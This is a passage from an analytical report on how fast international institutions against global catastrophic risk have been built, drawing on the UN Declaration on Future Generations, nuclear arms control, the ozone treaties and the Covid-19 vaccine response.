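The United Nations University traces the principle through the Brundtland report of 1987, the Rio Earth Summit of 1992 and a UNESCO declaration of 1997. In 2021 the Secretary-General proposed an envoy in *Our Common Agenda*. A later United Nations policy brief also suggested better use of foresight, a declaration setting out duties to future generations, and a forum in which governments would help one another fulfil those duties. Before governments adopted any declaration, the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford (2024) warned that it would not be implemented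 automatically and argued for both the envoy and the forum.

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, with a Declaration on Future Generations annexed to it. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, describes the Declaration as the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. However, governments only took note of the Secretary-General's proposal for an envoy, according to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a United Nations page that tracks progress on the Declaration.

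Weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said the Secretary-General intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) took this as a sign that the UN was moving fast. But in June 2025 a budget committee of member states declined to fund the post. UN staff had the terms of reference ready by July, but the UN then put the appointment on hold, citing its finances and a reform programme called UN80. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80 from Itself* explains that the programme arose mainly because the UN urgently needed to cut its budget by 20 per cent, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding. In March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how it creates and reviews mandates, but in August Tilbury reported that the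 appointment was still on hold.

Some quieter work has continued. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* lists a network of staff across the UN system who would promote long-term thinking. The network was due to first meet in early 2026, but in August Tilbury still called it "incoming". Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations to press other governments. The General Assembly will review the Declaration in 2028. Tilbury thinks these routine arrangements may prove as important as an envoy, but she leaves open whether they are strong enough.

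The European Union moved faster: the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026, within eighteen months of the Declaration. The strategy has a named commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028. The Commission already had staff, money and authority, so it did not need to create an institution first. But much of the strategy concerns housing, education, health care and the distribution of wealth, so it offers little direct protection against extinction.

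The Club of Rome's *With climate change now at our doors* (2024), which gives its authors' views and not the organisation's position, criticises the Pact as superficial and incremental. It faults the summit's commitments for lacking concrete targets and adequate money and relying too much on existing frameworks. It calls for a declaration of planetary emergency, reform of the Security Council and its veto, a coalition of ambitious countries, and international citizens' assemblies. Reforming the veto is an odd way to speed up action, because each of the five permanent members can block any amendment to the UN Charter. The coalition could start much sooner because it needs only willing members, although the countries that create the most danger might not join.

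The UN's experience supports Gardiner's diagnosis better than his remedy. When money ran short, governments would not pay for, among other things, a post meant to represent the future, much as Gardiner would expect. But if they will not fund one envoy with no power over them, they seem unlikely to accept permanent institutions that could constrain them. Gardiner might reply that an envoy promises too little to inspire anyone, and that a proposal with a real chance of changing things would attract more support. One case, in the middle of a financial crisis, cannot rule that out. Even so, governments took note of the proposal for an envoy only three years after it was made, and two years later nobody held the post.

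### One central body or many scattered ones

Gardiner and Ord both want a body with a wide remit. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at how such bodies have worked in other fields, mostly trade and the environment. Their subject was AI, for which governments and researchers have since proposed several new bodies. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping agreements cover the environment.

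A central body has more power over its members and over other organisations. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. The agreement to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which became a serious problem for efforts to limit greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict. Separate bodies also cost more, because each needs its own experts and secretariat, and poorer countries can't afford to send people to every meeting.

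But central bodies are slow to create. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and another eight passed before it entered into force. Talks seem to take much longer when more parties are involved. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties does not fully explain the delay, but the comparison is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repeat the Philadelphia Convention with the whole world. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over a new technology to be especially slow when a few countries have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments.

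Central bodies can also be brittle. An interest group that wants to capture the rules has only one place to lobby. The features that keep an institution stable can also stop it adapting. When one body is responsible for everything, its failure is more serious, whereas a scattered system would fail as completely only if all its parts failed at once. But scattered systems have gaps and rivalries, and powerful countries can take an issue to whichever forum suits them. Scattered systems do sometimes organise themselves, as when many trade agreements grew into the WTO, but that took decades.

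Wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators watered down the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and it later withdrew anyway. An institution for existential risk would face a severe form of this problem, because it needs the most powerful countries, which run the most dangerous programmes and have the most to lose from strict rules. Cihon and colleagues suggest that governments might sometimes start with a smaller group of willing countries, or split a large agreement into parts that powerful countries could accept one at a time. Either approach would provide some protection earlier, but would not create the comprehensive body that Gardiner wants.

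### The danger of locking in a bad design

Robustness is usually an advantage, but an institution built to survive changes of government will also preserve its own mistakes. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in an inadequate structure could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective body can take the place of a better one, and if it fails publicly, the failure could discredit the next proposal before anyone has considered it properly.

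The model in which every century carries the same risk gives a rough idea of how much caution this justifies. Suppose governments can found an institution now that would permanently halve the risk, but there is some chance that it will turn out useless and impossible to replace. Suppose too that spending longer on the design would remove this chance. The delay is then worthwhile if that chance is higher than the chance of a catastrophe during the delay. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the chance of a catastrophe in any one decade is about 2 per cent, so ten more years of preparation would be worthwhile if they removed more than about a 2 per cent chance of a permanently useless institution.

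The case for patience is strong, but it assumes that more planning would remove the institution's flaw. People might learn more from running an imperfect institution than from another decade of drafting. Waiting is also more harmful if the coming decade is unusually dangerous. And if governments can repair the institution later, they have less reason to delay founding it.

Cihon and colleagues mention several ways to keep an institution repairable. Governments can renegotiate its terms at fixed intervals, start with a small core and add to it, write principles instead of detailed rules, or include a sunset clause, which ends the arrangement on a set date unless members renew it. All of these have a drawback for anyone who wants protection to last for centuries. A clause that lets governments close a failing body also lets them close a successful one, perhaps because it has worked so well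 that the danger seems remote. If Gardiner is right, the problem is worse, because the generation that can amend the rules is the one they should restrain.

### What national governments could do on ordinary grounds

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the US government should apply to catastrophes the same cost-benefit test it already uses for transport and environmental rules, which would need no new global institution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they get a 17 per cent chance of one within a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

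Shulman and Thornley's set of measures includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At about $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth about $1.27 trillion. Even if they count all of it as arriving ten years later and discount it by 7 per cent a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

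Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 per cent of the years of life saved. Shulman and Thornley's case therefore doesn't depend on concern for future generations, or on fixing the institutional failure that Gardiner describes. If they are right, governments are neglecting the people who elect them, and ordinary politics could address this.

The weak point is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody has a way of testing that judgement. With the other cautious assumptions unchanged, the measures would fail the cost-benefit test if they cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points. However, Shulman and Thornley chose 0.1 points to be cautious, and think 0.5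 is a better estimate. The case for the pandemic measures is also much firmer than the case for the others, because it can be made from Covid-19 alone. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another like it by 0.2 points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect those measures to cost.

Shulman and Thornley's approach gives little support to refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save only a small share of the people alive today. They would fund refuges from what citizens are willing to give for the sake of the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. The approach also excludes measures that would reduce existential risk but cost more than present people would pay for their own safety. They expect to lose little by this, because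 they think the cheap measures are also the most effective. This is plausible for the dangers they discuss, but harder to judge for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

Coordination between countries is a larger gap. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost. Small countries face the same problem with much cheaper measures, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Even the list of measures for the United States includes some it cannot carry out alone, such as restoring a missile treaty with Russia or getting international inspectors the power to investigate suspected biological weapons.

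Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't guarantee that a programme will keep going. President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion to prevent pandemics. Lawmakers dropped the money when they turned the bill into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, while people were still dying of Covid-19.

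## Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer: how fast past agreements came

The worked example of a late institution assumed governments would need thirty years to build it. Governments have often acted much faster on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, sometimes within months of a frightening event. But the fastest agreements required little of the states that made them. The proposal that would have given an international body the most power, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had effectively failed within a year.

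### The Baruch Plan

The idea of international control of atomic energy predates the first atomic explosion. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw an arms race, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of what these early efforts can teach about later technologies, reports that the appeal mainly made Roosevelt think Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

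The Acheson-Lilienthal report followed with a detailed plan in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape, assumed that inspectors alone could not stop states from building bombs. So it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's supply of fissionable raw materials and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

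Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan in his speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would own or manage all dangerous activities, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the earlier report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

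Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and then work out how to check compliance. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Inspection was the harder of the two disputes. Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium before the United States gave up anything of similar value. Henry Wallace, then US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have solved this, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown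 them which Soviet sites to bomb.

The quarrel over the veto probably mattered less, although it attracted more attention. In 1946 Time magazine reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic". Several prominent Americans thought it was also pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was crucial, which left him little room to compromise.

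At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. According to the Department of Energy's history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech.

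Nobody arranged a stopgap during those three years. The United States went on making bombs while it negotiated, and the Soviet Union continued its crash programme. Their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

More time would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, where their conventional forces were shrinking.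 Most did not look more than about a decade ahead, and they expected the US to keep its nuclear lead for that long. One US war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymaking would not have been enough either. They can imagine the plan succeeding only if history had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945, if the two powers had been equally strong, or if their leaders had cared far more about the long term. In the risk model, the plan failed because the probability p that governments would build the institution was very low, and a shorter lead time would not have changed that. Nobody tried Bohr's idea of starting talks before the bomb existed, which might have had a better chance.

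Still, Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that governments discussed the plan at all, given how much sovereignty they would have lost. They credit fear of the bomb, revulsion at the Second World War, the founding of the UN and other institutions, and a well-organised campaign by scientists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the episode. One of those lessons should be that a crisis makes people consider violence as well as cooperation. While only the United States had the bomb, several generals and newspaper columnists called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and even Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one.

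### Agreements that followed a shock

The Cuban Missile Crisis led to two agreements within a year. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which was working by the end of August. The idea was already several years old. The link was cheap, revealed no secrets and left both arsenals unchanged, so neither government had much to lose. It stayed in use after the Soviet Union collapsed, though it can help only when leaders want to talk.

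The other agreement was the Partial Test Ban Treaty, whose lead time depends almost entirely on when one starts counting. American, British and Soviet negotiators opened their final talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Their governments signed the treaty on 5 August, 21 days later according to ADST (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats. It entered into force on 10 October. But governments had begun negotiating over a test ban in May 1955, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Counted from then, the treaty took almost eight and a half years to enter into force.

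*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains why the treaty took so long. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere. In 1954 fallout from an American test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of the crew. Public alarm grew, but the governments could not agree on how to detect violations of a ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit a suspicious site.

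Meanwhile the three countries tried a stopgap. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958, and by November all three had stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until Khrushchev ended it in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium had only postponed some of these tests, so it did less good than its length suggests. Still, it took only months to arrange, and it gave the world a pause in fallout while the talks went on.

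A crisis also set the negotiations back. In the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on much of a treaty and hoped to settle the rest at a summit in Paris, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended that chance. The Cuban crisis made both governments keener to agree, but it did not resolve the dispute over inspection. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year, Kennedy was prepared to consider as few as five, and neither would compromise further. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

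The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections when the Moscow talks opened. The American and British envoys then said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as a first step. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that excluding underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. Washington had proposed similar limits in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected them until late spring 1963. So the final talks were short because the parties had already spent years learning what they could not agree on.

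The treaty did much for public health because the superpowers stopped testing in the open air, though France and China continued for many years. A 2001 study tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine. The parties promised in the preamble to seek an end to all tests, but governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that ban has still not entered into force. The 1963 treaty was also hard to strengthen, because any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. When other members tried in 1991 to extend it to underground tests, the United States refused.

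The Early Notification Convention was faster still. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, when Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. On 26 September, governments adopted the convention, which requires states to report any accident likely to affect their neighbours. It entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

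The convention on reporting nuclear accidents entered into force quickly after Chernobyl, partly because it needed the consent of only three states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also shortened the response because it already existed, with lawyers, a meeting place and voluntary guidelines from the previous year that negotiators could turn into a treaty. But the duty to report does not make reactors any safer, and it does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it entered into force in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl.

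### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953. Its statute entered into force in July 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post on the earlier plan's failure, calls the agency much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, which is fair. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. It doesn't own the world's uranium or run its reactors, and at first it could inspect only where states had agreed to let it. Governments could therefore accept it without giving up their weapons or the option of building them.

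The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) greatly expanded the work of IAEA inspectors. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1961, states began signing it in 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

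Los Alamos National Laboratory sees the Baruch Plan's legacy in today's nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that track nuclear material. If so, some of what Baruch proposed arrived about 24 years later, without international ownership and without the superpowers giving up their bombs. This suggests that a failed proposal can still shape what comes later, but it is less encouraging for anyone who needs protection soon. The world spent most of those years in an unrestrained arms race, and the Cuban crisis happened during them.

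The NPT has held up better than many people expected. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances, cost and American pressure also kept countries from building bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. But the IAEA has shown some robustness. After the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme near sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones, though each state must choose to accept it.

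The limits on American and Russian weapons have lasted less well. The two countries hold most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles on land ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty to cap the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it. Each of these treaties had reduced or contained dangers for years. But each could end when one government withdrew or the treaty's term expired, whereas the IAEA and the NPT have survived several defections.

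### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops. It is unclear whether unchecked ozone loss would have met Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, but it would have been severe, global and very slow to reverse.

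National governments acted first. The United States banned most CFC spray cans from 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Other propellants were cheap, so the bans cost little. World production of CFCs fell for several years, then rose again in the early 1980s as other uses grew. These bans delayed some of the damage to the ozone layer but could not have prevented it.

Formal talks on a treaty began in January 1982. The countries that had banned CFCs in spray cans wanted everyone else to do the same, while the European Community preferred its existing cap on production capacity. The two sides could not agree, so in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. On its own, the convention would look like an agreement that only expresses a hope.

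Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen sharply. Talks on binding limits resumed in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It entered into force in January 1989. The first version required developed countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, and it gave developing countries ten more years. Scientists soon found that this would not be enough, and the parties tightened the limits repeatedly. In London in 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later the developed countries moved their date up to 1996. In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the substitutes whose effect on the climate Cihon and colleagues cite as a drawback of separate treaties.

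The protocol could grow like this because its text provided for changes. Panels of experts report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which chemicals industry could do without. The parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit binds every party without further ratification. Countries therefore give up a small but real amount of sovereignty, whereas under the test ban each of the three original parties can block any change to the treaty. Adding a new chemical to the protocol still requires an amendment that countries ratify separately.

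Voting rules alone would not have been enough if cutting CFCs had remained expensive. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed the work when rules became likely again, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The first agreement's limits were weak, but they gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made stricter limits cheaper and easier to accept.

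The protocol also barred its parties from buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later from selling them any or importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries join, those outside lose more of their market, until staying out costs more than joining. A fund set up in 1990 pays developing countries' extra costs, which gave them another reason to join. Every country has now ratified the protocol. Trade restrictions are a partial answer to the free-rider problem that Thorstad raises about safety from extinction, though they work only where the danger comes from something that countries trade.

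The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the rules. Full recovery would then come some ninety years after the first warning, mainly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists have also caught at least one serious breach. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The scientists relied on air measurements, so they didn't need permission to enter factories. Nuclear inspectors rarely have that advantage, and no substitute for nuclear weapons has led the nuclear powers to give them up.

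### Does major reform need a catastrophe?

The table counts from a proposal, a shock or the start of talks, whichever gives the clearest date.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Took effect | Lead time | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Speech, June 1946 | Never | None | |
| IAEA | Proposal, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Control of existing weapons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | First talks, May 1955 | October 1963 | 8 years 5 months | Underground tests |
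| Hotline | Cuban crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months | Any limit on weapons |
| NPT | UN resolution, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months | A date for disarmament |
| Early Notification Convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months | Reactor safety |
| Vienna Convention | First talks, January 1982 | September 1988 | 6 years 8 months | Any limit on CFCs |
| Montreal Protocol | Talks on limits, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month | Full elimination, added in 1990 |

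Every arrangement that took effect took less than thirty years. But none is the general body that Ord proposes, and the quickest either imposed light duties or built on years of earlier work. A single figure for how long institutions take would therefore be misleading. A government can reasonably hope to set up an emergency hotline within a year, while a treaty that needs inspectors on rival powers' territory may take decades or never happen.

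These cases give mixed support to Piper's claim that a body with real authority would probably be created only after a devastating catastrophe. The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the deadliest war in history and the destruction of two cities, so a catastrophe was not sufficient. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can adopt binding, costly and lasting rules without one. Measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole had frightened people, but no disaster had occurred, and governments signed before scientists had established that CFCs were the cause. The Cuban crisis helped bring about the test ban, which gives some support to Ord's suggestion that a near miss might be enough.

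A more limited version of Piper's claim survives. The ozone treaties give no international body authority over any country's weapons. The IAEA comes closer, but the great powers exempted their own arsenals from it. None of these cases includes a body with power over the strongest states' most dangerous programmes, with or without a prior catastrophe, so we cannot tell from them what it would take to create one. They suggest that a catastrophe would help less than Piper implies, because the rivalry that makes such a body necessary can continue after the catastrophe, as it did in 1946.

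Shocks seem to help most when a workable draft already exists. The test ban negotiators could return to limits that Washington had been proposing since 1959, and the Chernobyl negotiators had the IAEA's guidelines. *How to save the world*, which the UN expert Sam Daws wrote for Together First, a campaign on global catastrophic risks, quotes the economist Milton Friedman on this point. Friedman thought that people's actions in a crisis depend on the ideas already around, so somebody has to keep alternatives available until they become politically possible. This is the best justification for working on a proposal like Ord's long before any government wants it.

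Daws accepts the argument but thinks it suits researchers better than campaigners. He warns that sweeping reforms with no path to adoption will go unused, and that trying to replace existing institutions while cooperation is declining will probably produce something worse. He adds that a crisis can break a society or improve it, depending partly on how equal the society is and how accountable its institutions are. The nuclear cases fit this warning, since the U-2 incident wrecked one agreement and the Berlin crisis helped end another. Anyone planning to use the next shock needs to allow for the chance that it will make governments less willing to cooperate.

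A few famous cases can support only some of these conclusions. One success refutes the claim that governments never act without a catastrophe, but it can't show how often they act without one. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and a list of well-known treaties will make success look more common than it is. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is a single observation, and that one large shock to the decisions could have changed the outcome. They suggest learning from how people in the episode formed their beliefs and responded to one another, and putting less weight on how it ended. The inspection dispute is useful evidence in this sense because it came up in 1946 and again throughout the test ban talks, under different leaders and over different proposals.

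Every crisis in the nuclear record also ended without a nuclear war between the superpowers, but if one had ended in extinction, nobody would have been left to record that the warning came too late. The record therefore tends to make relying on the next near miss as a warning look safer than it is.

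## Covid-19 and the pandemic treaty: emergency response and slow negotiation

Covid-19 did not threaten human survival, but it severely tested the world's ability to respond to a global danger. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), told the UN in September 2026 that it had caused more than 20 million excess deaths (allAfrica, *WHO Director-General's remarks at the High-Level Meeting*). Governments tried both approaches that Ord's critics and defenders argue about. They immediately spent heavily on vaccines, and in December 2021 they agreed to negotiate a treaty for future pandemics. The first vaccines took less than a year, but by November 2026, almost five years after agreeing to negotiate, governments still could not sign the treaty.

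### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. On 2 December Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, the first to have passed a large trial. Health workers gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many lives the vaccines saved in their first year. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives based on officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which include Covid-19 deaths that nobody recorded as such. The higher figure is 63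 per cent of the deaths the model predicted without vaccines. Both estimates assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, so the true figure may well be lower, though longer restrictions would also have done harm.

One explanation for the speed is that researchers had done much of the work beforehand. They had studied coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and MERS, a deadlier relative, since it appeared in 2012. They knew which viral protein to target and how to hold it in a shape that trains the immune system well. Moderna and BioNTech had spent about a decade on messenger RNA, which gives the body's own cells the instructions to make that protein. Moderna therefore settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the genome. A team at Oxford University had already used its own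 method to make a MERS vaccine and tested it in people.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was part of this groundwork. CEPI is a partnership of governments and foundations that funds vaccines against diseases too rare to attract companies. Scientists proposed such a fund in 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and CEPI began work in January 2017 with $460 million. MERS was one of its first targets. By the end of January 2020 it was funding work on several Covid-19 vaccines, including Moderna's.

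The rival explanation is that vaccines arrived quickly because of emergency money and national governments. The United States alone committed more than $10 billion to its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed. Companies normally finish each stage of testing before paying for the next, and build factories last, because most candidate vaccines fail. Governments took on that financial risk, so companies could run the stages side by side and start production before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, the first to succeed, had no money from CEPI. It had a large German grant and an American order for 100 million doses, placed months before the trial results. The pandemic also shortened the trials, because enough volunteers soon caught the virus to show whether a vaccine protected them.

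Early research may not produce a vaccine without an emergency. Eight years after scientists identified the MERS virus, there was still no licensed vaccine against it, because there was little money and there were too few patients for a large trial. Heavy spending does not guarantee a vaccine either. Governments have spent heavily on HIV for decades without getting one, although HIV is a much harder target. China's main Covid-19 vaccines used killed virus, a method many decades old, so their makers produced a usable vaccine within a year without messenger RNA. However, one of them, Sinovac, had already tested a similar vaccine against SARS in people in 2004.

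Emergency money probably shortened the years that trials and factory construction usually take, while earlier research gave governments something worth funding in the first month. That research would have been worth its cost even if it saved only a few months, because in Watson and colleagues' model, having no vaccine for the first year leads to up to 19.8 million more deaths.

This supports building institutions early, but gives less support to the kind Ord proposes. Most of what helped in 2020 came from university laboratories, companies and national agencies, none of which needed a treaty. Among new international bodies, CEPI has the best claim to have helped. A few willing governments and foundations were able to create it in about eighteen months because they didn't need others to agree.

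### COVAX and the unequal supply

Distributing vaccines fairly between countries was a task for an international body, but none was ready to do it. In 2020 WHO, CEPI and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. Its first doses reached Ghana in February 2021, eleven weeks after vaccination began in Britain, which was fast for a scheme that had not existed a year earlier.

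COVAX delivered too few doses. It aimed to deliver 2 billion by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. It also aimed to cover 20 per cent of the population in the poorer countries it supplied with donors' money, and WHO's target for every country was 40 per cent. Many countries reached neither. Watson and colleagues blame governments that obtained more than their share of the supply, companies that did not meet their contracts with COVAX, and doses that arrived unpredictably or close to expiry. India, home of COVAX's most important manufacturer, held back exports in spring 2021 while its own epidemic surged. Some people also refused vaccines that were available.

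The table gives Watson and colleagues' figures for the first year, using excess deaths.

| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths averted | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 8.0 million | 66 |
| Upper middle | 50.1% | 4.2 million | 37 |
| Lower middle | 29.8% | 7.4 million | 22 |
| Low | 3.6% | 0.18 million | 3 |

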